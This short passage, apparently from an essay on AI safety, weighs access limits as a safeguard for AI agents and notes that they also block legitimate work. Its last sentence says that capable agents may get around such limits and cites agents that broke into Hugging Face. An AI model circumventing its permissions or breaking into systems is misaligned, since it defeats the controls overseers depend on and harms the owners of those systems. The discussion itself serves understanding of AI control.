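Limiting an agent's access is the safeguard that depends least on understanding the agent. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it directly, whichever proxy it follows. But it also can't do legitimate work that needs the permission, and a capable agent may find a way around the limits, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.
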